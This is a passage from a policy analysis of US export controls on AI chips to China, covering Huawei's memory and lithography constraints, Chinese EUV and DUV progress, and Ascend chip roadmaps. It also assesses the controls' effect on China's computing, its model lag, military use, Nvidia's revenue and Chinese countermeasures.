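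Huawei would also need the logic dies. If its 2028 chip uses twice as much silicon as the Ascend 950 to get twice the speed, 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 71,000 wafers a month. That is nearly 90% of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027.

Doubling or even tripling CXMT's HBM output would therefore not threaten Nvidia's lead in 2028, but it could still matter a great deal inside China. Eleven million H100-equivalents in one year would be more than three times the computing power that all Chinese companies can use today, including what they rent abroad. Analysts who call an advance minor should say whether they are comparing it with Nvidia's output or with China's present capacity.

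### The EUV prototype

An EUV machine that worked in a factory would remove SMIC's most basic handicap. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype, with Huawei coordinating the companies and institutes involved. Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. According to two people with knowledge of the project, it filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip.

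The engineers built the prototype partly with components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. This got them a test machine sooner, but second-hand parts cannot supply a production line. Each ASML EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. The prototype's optics are its weakest part because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as those Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML.

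Progress on a single component is easier to announce. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. ASML's production machines reached about 250 watts in the late 2010s. At 15 watts, a machine with the same optics and light-sensitive film would need nearly 17 times as long for each exposure. Langdao Silex says 90% of its components are Chinese, but that means little if the other 10% includes the parts that are hardest to make.

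Forecasts of Chinese lithography look contradictory until one checks what each of them is forecasting:

| Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (goal) | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| UBS | Chinese EUV machines | Probably after 2036 |
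| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion machines | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037–2044 |

The UBS forecasts come from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history. It judged the Shenzhen prototype about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Counting from the start of each country's EUV effort gives the later dates in the table.

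One company's history is weak evidence. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, have hired people who developed them, and have far more state money behind them. But ASML had the world's best suppliers and worked closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. If the Chinese project moved twice as fast as ASML, large-scale production would begin in 2031 or 2032. The prototype is therefore very unlikely to add any H100-equivalents this decade. TSMC aims to have a 1.4 nm-class process in production by 2029.

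### The domestic immersion machine

China's immersion DUV machine is much closer to use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July 2026 that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and begun production. Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

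Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, so the machine was a product undergoing qualification. Potkin's source said it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. According to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), ASML makes about 130 machines a year.

The programme targets 28 nm chips, which need much less precise alignment than 7 nm chips made with multipatterning. Aishengna's machines could still help with 7 nm production indirectly, by taking over work on older chips and freeing ASML machines for it. But China already has more than 300 DUV machines, so another 25 would add at most about 8%. HBM also probably limits production of Huawei's best chips more than lithography does, so Aishengna's machines are unlikely to add many H100-equivalents before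 2028.

For now, Aishengna's programme is mainly insurance against tighter controls. Its immersion machines would matter much more if the MATCH Act or a similar measure cut off ASML's sales and servicing in China. A factory processing 50,000 7 nm wafers a month might need about 43 immersion machines, so 25 accurate ones could equip more than half of it.

Repeat orders from SMIC would be the best sign of progress. Chinese factories have long avoided domestic lithography because ASML's machines produce more wafers with fewer faults. In November 2026 SMEE said its chipmaking machines were moving into volume production, with over 90% of key components sourced in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). AI Futures Project found that SMEE had achieved sustained sales only of its oldest type of machine. The claim therefore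 matters for AI chips only if it covers immersion machines and SMIC or another advanced factory keeps buying them.

### LogicFolding

Huawei also plans to make denser chips without EUV, using a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers divide a circuit between two dies, place one on top of the other, and join tiny copper pads on their faces. This technique, hybrid bonding, allows many more connections than the solder bumps that usually join the layers of HBM. Some signals can then travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die on a long wire, which saves time and power.

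Huawei says that folding part of its 2026 phone processor increased density by 54%, reduced power by 41% and raised the peak clock speed by 13%. It calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. By that measure, density rises from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026 and 292 million in 2030. Huawei then expects a jump to 400 million in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. A teardown could check the phone chip's density, but not how many chips Huawei had to discard.

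Stacking does not put more transistors on a wafer. A chip with two full layers uses twice as much silicon, so SMIC would need twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips, and more to replace chips that fail in bonding. LogicFolding suits a company that has plenty of wafers but little HBM, because it can put more computing beside each memory stack. If SMIC's wafer supply is the limit, LogicFolding gives Huawei fewer, faster chips and little extra computing in total.

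Yield makes the method harder to use for AI chips. A factory that bonds whole wafers cannot choose which dies to pair, so both dies in a pair have to work. The table starts from Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with a 70% yield and applies the same defect density to larger dies:

| Die | Area | Single dies that work | Two-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
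| Ascend 950 die | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Near the largest possible size | 800 mm² | 12% | Under 2% |

A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it then has to place each die separately. Heat is also a problem, because the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

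Huawei plans to improve the method on phones before using it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies too, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates Feynman's density at over 500 million transistors per square millimetre if both layers use that process, compared with 137 million for Huawei's 2028 Ascend chip. Huawei's figures may not be comparable with Epoch AI's. Huawei's starting point of 155 million is 37% higher than Epoch AI's figure for SMIC's best process, so Huawei and Epoch AI probably count transistors differently.

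Export controls do little to stop the two-layer version, because Huawei's partners can legally buy most of the bonding tools. Adding a third layer requires vertical connections through the silicon, and BIS already restricts some of the tools that make them. Huawei will probably need at least three layers to reach its 2031 density.

### The faster Ascend schedule

In September 2025 Huawei scheduled the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028 (Fortune, 2025). A year later Huawei moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and promised a new chip every year through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

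Huawei's recent record makes the new date believable. In June 2026 it moved the 950DT's launch on its own cloud up from the fourth quarter to August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). By September, buyers were paying over 250,000 yuan for the chip. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, so Huawei would not have to wait for a new process.

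The specifications below come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and Huawei may have changed them since.

| Chip | Original date | New date | H100-equivalents | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | August 2026 | 0.505 | 144 | 4 |
| 960 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 1.01 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | Not given | 2.02 | 288 | 14.4 |

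Launching a faster chip earlier would not increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese HBM could support 240,000 950DTs in 2026, with 96 gigabytes each, which would equal about 121,000 H100s. The same memory would supply only 80,000 Ascend 960s, equal to 81,000 H100s. As long as HBM limits production, switching to the 960 would therefore reduce Huawei's total computing output by a third. Switching to the 970 would increase it, because the 970 is twice as fast as the 960 and uses the same amount of memory.

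Huawei expects the 960DT to depend mostly on Korean memory, which it cannot buy legally. "Ready" may also mean only that the design is finished or samples exist. Since an Ascend takes about eight months to make, large shipments in March 2027 would have to come from wafers that SMIC started around July 2026.

Still, releasing the Ascend 960 three quarters earlier than planned would narrow the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips for a while. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have about 17.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of Huawei's, which fits a comparison with the Ascend 950. If the 960 reaches its planned speed, Nvidia's chip would be just under nine times as fast. The number of chips Huawei can make would still depend on memory.

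### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

A model that runs on Ascend chips is better evidence about Huawei's software than about its factories. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei had adapted its full line of large Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's V4 by the day the model was released. DeepSeek had given Huawei's engineers early access so they could tune the software, but did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same. Alibaba and Tencent were offering V4 on their clouds within hours of its release.

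Running V4 takes only a small group of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the model has up to a trillion parameters, with about 37 billion active for each token. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and eight Ascend 950PRs have 1,024 gigabytes in total. A dozen chips would leave room for users' conversations. An operator can serve more people by adding groups, and if a chip fails, the operator can move that group's users to another group.

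Training is different because thousands of chips have to work on the same model for weeks. Suppose DeepSeek used 10,000 Ascend 950s to train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, and with the chips running at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, this would take about 26 days. Huawei makes enough chips for that, but at the 0.1% daily failure rate assumed earlier, about ten would fail every day, and the software would have to recover each time without losing much work.

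DeepSeek reportedly used Ascends for part of V4's training, which suggests some progress since its failed attempt with R2. Convincing evidence that Ascends can train a leading model would include which stage of training they were used for, how many were used, how long they ran and how often they stopped. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, wrote in 2026 that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because of its software.

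Although V4 adds no chips, better software can make every installed Ascend more useful. If software could raise the 910C from the reported 60% of an H100's speed to its rated 79%, it would help as much as making about a third more chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve faster as more Chinese developers use it and find its faults.

### Too much credit and too little

Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, treated the EUV prototype as if it were production capacity. It wrote that December 2025 "marked a structural shift in the global technological balance of power", although the machine had not made any working chips. Investors may have made a similar mistake in July 2026, when ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day after a report that a Chinese company would build about five immersion machines that year.

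The opposite error is to assume that nothing is happening because a finished product is far away. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. By then, the Shenzhen prototype, the most advanced Chinese lithography project yet reported, was already producing EUV light. Fouquet may still be right about commercial machines, but anyone who stopped watching because of his remark would have missed the prototype.

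A new report should usually move a forecast only a little. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented Aishengna's production as an embarrassment for AI Futures Project's forecast, which was barely a month old. But the forecast was about large-scale production of 7 nm chips, and Aishengna had only begun to build machines aimed at 28 nm. AI Futures Project had expected a Chinese machine in 2027 comparable to one that ASML shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it came about a year early. ASML and TSMC took six to nine years to get from the 2009 machine to 7 nm. Adding that to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than the 2033 to 2036 that AI Futures Project had calculated from the Yuliangsheng prototype.

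## Whether the controls achieve their aim

BIS has never published a target for the controls, such as a maximum number of chips in China or a minimum lead for American models. An analyst can still turn its stated aims into measurements:

| Aim | Measure | Success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Limit China's computing | H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies | Far fewer than they could otherwise have bought |
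| Keep Chinese models behind | Months until a Chinese model matches an American one | A longer delay than without controls |
| Deny military use | Restricted chips in Chinese military programmes | Few chips, or slower programmes |
| Protect US revenue and leadership | US sales and share of AI computing worldwide | Little lost revenue, and a lead that lasts |

China's AI computing capacity has to be compared with what it would have been without the controls, since AI computing has grown everywhere since 2022. The aims of the controls can also conflict. Selling H200 chips to Alibaba raises American revenue but also adds to Chinese capacity.

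### The two positions

McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving computing as the one big American advantage. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also wants tight controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China" (quoted in EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

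According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic argues that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing, because AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help. Anthropic also wants frontier developers to slow down for safety, but thinks the United States can risk that only if China slows down too.

Jensen Huang argued against tighter controls in a statement to House committees on 1 December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He warned that restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market to grow in, and that America would repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". Two days later he told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He therefore accepts that China should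 have less access to these chips than America, but disagrees with McGuire about how much less.

Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.

### China's capacity without the controls

McGuire says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of the output that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 would be equivalent to 4.6 to 5.8 million H100s, but would consist of 1.2 to 1.5 million chips. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost $47 billion to $59 billion. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, so the estimate is at least about the right size.

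In 2026 Chinese designers will probably supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and licensed H200s perhaps 0.1 million. Smuggling would add roughly 0.8 million if the $11 billion of suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis found was all in Blackwell chips. The total would be 2 million, less than half of what Nvidia alone might have sold Chinese companies without the controls.

China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen anyway, because American companies have spent so heavily on AI. McGuire says US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies had received one-eighth of Nvidia's output, in line with that spending, they would have got 2.9 million H100-equivalents, which is still more than 2 million. The controls also caused part of the spending gap, since a company that cannot buy chips has little reason to build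 data centres.

These figures leave out the chips that Huawei could have made with continued access to TSMC, and those that SMIC could have made with EUV machines. They also leave out new rentals of computing abroad, which reduce the shortfall. The controls have clearly cut China's supply of computing, probably by more than half when counting only chips that Chinese companies own.

### If Nvidia sold three million H200s

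In December 2025 McGuire calculated what China would gain from looser controls. He assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, or about 9% and 3% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in those years. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he compared these exports with his high estimate of Huawei's output (2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027). He concluded that China could not produce as much computing power in a year as the 2026 H200s would provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

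On McGuire's assumptions, 3 million H200s would provide more computing power than all the AI chips China makes in 2027. The H200s equal 3 million H100s in processing speed, while Huawei's 4 million Ascend 950s equal about 2 million. If Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing, the whole country would produce about 2.5 million H100-equivalents that year. McGuire also considered an equal split of the H200s among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would get 750,000 chips in 2026, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

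His figure of 3 million sales is harder to defend. At about $31,000 each, the chips would cost $93 billion, nearly twice Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market. BIS's later cap would have allowed fewer than 1.6 million at first. Beijing then delayed imports, and only about 100,000 chips seem to have reached users.

McGuire's warning therefore applies better to unrestricted sales than to the policy BIS adopted. But even 1.6 million H200s would have provided more computing power than all Chinese chip designers are adding in 2026. If Beijing approves the imports, the H200 policy could still undo much of what the controls have achieved.

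### Two policies to 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios compare the AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. Under a transactional policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would restrict such rentals, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

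| Policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In Rhodium Group's second scenario, strict enforcement doubles the computing gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This would require Chinese companies to lose about half of the computing they are otherwise expected to have. That is plausible, because rented and smuggled chips made up about 55% of the computing available to them in early 2026. But smuggled chips already in China will keep running, so most of the reduction would have to come from ending rentals and preventing new purchases.

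Some companies have already reacted to the November rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Owners of data centres with Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and lenders have paused financing for such projects.

By 2030, strict enforcement would multiply the American lead by 3.4 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only by 1.7 if it grows quickly. Controls on chips therefore increase the lead more when controls on chipmaking machines and memory also work.

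Rhodium Group considers each policy with both fast and slow growth in Chinese chipmaking. Huang argues that the policy affects the rate of growth, because Chinese factories grow faster when their customers cannot buy from Nvidia. If he is entirely right, strict enforcement would lead to fast growth and continued sales to slow growth, and the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead until then, but it would also mean lost sales and a stronger Chinese industry after 2030. Whether the larger early lead justifies these drawbacks depends largely on whether Anthropic is right that the next few years matter most.

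Rhodium Group itself expects a muddled path between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent measurements of the lag concern hacking, which governments test because it is dangerous. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of their tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Britain's AI Security Institute has also compared closed American models with several whose weights anyone can download, as has Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). McGuire gave a broader estimate in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

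| Source | Chinese models | Lag behind leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, as McGuire reads it | Kimi K3 | About 6 months on hacking |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months on hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months on hacking |
| McGuire | Chinese models generally | 6–8 months |

The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute measured through most of 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could now grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and American efforts to stop the copying of models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Tao, thinks the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive.

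China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. This can be consistent with the figures in months. Nearly every good model scores close to 100% on an easy test, so a small difference in scores may reflect a long delay. On a hard test, models only a short time apart can have very different scores. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the hacking assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2%. McGuire interprets that difference as a delay of about six months.

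A lag of six months may seem short for a country with so much less computing. But when AI improves quickly, even a large difference in computing amounts to only a few months:

Lag in years ≈ ln(ratio of computing) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

McGuire notes that the computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with one-sixth as much computing would be 15 months behind. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. If Chinese developers get these methods as soon as American ones do, their effective computing grows 12.6-fold a year (4.2 × 3), and the lag falls to 8.5 months.

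By the same formula, halving China's computing, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, would add a little over three months to the lag. This is only a rough indication of how much the controls can do, because it assumes that developers in both countries devote the same share of their computing to training. An extra three months would matter a great deal if AI were about to start building its own successors, but not much otherwise.

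A short lag is also weak evidence of how many people can use the models, because that depends on computing power too. China seems to have enough for simple uses, since an official Chinese estimate puts the number of generative AI users at more than 700 million by June 2026. A company needs far more to run millions of AI agents all day.

### Why the lag is weak evidence

Chinese developers say they are short of computing. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called the shortage its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. DeepSeek wrote there that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could use much of its own for research. These admissions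 are fairly credible because the companies need to impress customers and a government that wants to hear that Chinese chips are good enough, although a developer may also blame its chips for a disappointing model.

If computing is so scarce, Chinese developers must be making up for it in other ways. One is distillation, in which a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer benefits from computing that an American company paid for and that no estimate of China's capacity includes. The White House has accused Moonshot of doing this for Kimi K3. McGuire adds that K3 often calls itself Claude when asked, though a model can also pick up that habit from Claude's answers posted online. Distillation replaces only part of training, so the developer still needs chips for the rest.

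Many of those chips are American. The White House also said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned US chips in Thailand. Moonshot could not have imported these chips into China, but renting them in Thailand was generally legal at the time. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping such rentals after K3 appeared. If the White House is right, K3 is evidence of a gap in the controls, and we can learn little from it about what Chinese chips can do.

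Efficient training methods also make it harder to judge whether the controls work. A good Chinese model might mean that the controls do not work, or that its developers found ways to use fewer chips. Without the controls, they might have found the same methods and trained an even better model on more chips. The lag alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. A model trained from the start on Chinese chips, without distillation, would be a much better test.

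### Whether scarce computing slows research

The controls might also slow the search for better AI methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. It estimated how much computing the original researchers had used for each innovation, and which innovations a strict limit on computing would have prevented.

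Barnett concluded that export controls on AI chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett examined, and so would a limit on total operations equal to those used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed almost no computing to validate, although testing them at scale could take many chips.

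His figures probably understate how much computing power research needs. He counted only published experiments, not failed ones, and many innovations needed larger follow-up tests before anyone used them in a leading model. He also left out closed models and all work after pre-training, where developers have since found large improvements. But researchers with less computing power would probably use it more carefully, which would make the limits less harmful than they look.

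The amount of hardware used for innovations also grew about 2.1-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A Chinese company can rent about 758 from one operator without triggering the licence requirement, so the November rule may start to affect some research by then.

Barnett's finding concerns the discovery of methods. A developer still needs thousands of chips to train a large model with those methods, and more to serve its users. The controls may therefore do little to stop Chinese researchers from discovering new methods, while still limiting how much they can use them.

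### Military use

Keeping American chips away from China's military has the most political support of the controls' aims. At the December Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang used to say with certainty that China was not training weapons with American chips, but he did not give House members that assurance when he spoke to them that week (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*).

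This aim is also the hardest to achieve by limiting supply, because a weapons laboratory could run many simulations on a few hundred chips, and smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons institute had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it had been on a US export blacklist since 1997.

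The controls probably limit large military uses, such as running capable models for thousands of analysts or drones at once, more than small ones. For large uses, the Chinese military would have to compete with ByteDance and Alibaba for scarce computing, though the government can give it priority. Chinese military tenders for Nvidia chips are evidence of demand, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much the shortage has slowed any weapons programme.

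### Lost revenue

Huang's figure of $50 billion a year is large even for Nvidia. McGuire replies that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so a chip it cannot sell in China goes to another buyer. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to $130 billion in fiscal 2025, while the controls were in force. As long as other customers are waiting, the company loses little more than any premium a Chinese buyer would have paid. If demand elsewhere weakens, it will start to lose sales.

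Chinese restrictions, as well as American ones, now limit Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. Nvidia said the Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling as many H200s as its licences allowed, and it recorded a loss of $0.4 billion on the chips in half a year. Licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

The objection is stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines. China provided 39% of the sales of five leading toolmakers in 2024, and these companies may not be able to replace every order they lose. They also pay for much of their research from sales, so a large drop in sales could eventually weaken the American and allied lead that the controls are meant to protect.

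### Self-reliance and dependence

Huang said in 2025 that the controls had strengthened Chinese competitors. Some evidence supports this. Foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market is falling from 34% to 21% in a year, and DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted by Tao, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch to domestic chips.

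Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before the controls began in 2022, and set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, so the controls cannot have created that goal. Beijing also limits purchases of American chips, which makes it less likely that granting more export licences would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

Licensing more H200 exports to China would not necessarily take many sales from Huawei. Its Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026, and the prices of its chips were rising quickly. For now, an extra H200 would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. The shortage brings Huawei higher prices and more customers willing to improve its software, which should help it in later years. But Huawei needs money less than it needs memory and accurate chipmaking machines, both of which the controls restrict.

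The comparison with 5G has a similar weakness. Huawei became the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment while it could still order advanced chips from TSMC, and it made enough equipment to sell abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China owned and run by a Chinese company. That could change around 2030 if Huawei makes more chips than Chinese customers want, and Huang's warning would then be more convincing.

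Supporters of sales also hope that China's dependence on American chips will give Washington influence over Beijing. This works only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, and each cutoff gives Chinese buyers more reason to look elsewhere. Even so, some dependence remains. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that run it are American, according to McGuire.

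### China's countermeasures

China's strongest response has been to restrict exports of its own materials. It produces almost all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and fast electronics, and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in powerful magnets. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after BIS announced the controls on high-bandwidth memory.

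In April 2025 China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them, this time in response to American tariffs. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago car factory for about a week in May because it lacked magnets. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing all gallium and germanium supplies from China would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a small amount for the country but a serious loss for the companies affected.

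China also copied the American method of reaching goods made abroad. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced that it would require licences for foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. In November China suspended those rules for a year and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was a success for Beijing, because the rule would have closed one of the easiest ways around the Entity List.

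Beijing restricts know-how too. It has long banned the export of technology for separating rare earths, and in December 2023 it added technology for making rare-earth magnets. These bans work like the American controls on lithography machines, by making it harder for a rival to build its own supply. They also have the drawback that Huang sees in the American controls, because they give customers a strong reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. A new mine or magnet factory takes years to build, so China keeps its influence for now.

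In October 2025, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list and barred Chinese organisations from sharing information with it. This came days after the public learned what the company had found inside Huawei's Ascend 910C. TechInsights can still buy Huawei's phones, but it may struggle to get AI chips without Chinese help, so the US government may take longer to learn what the next Ascend contains.
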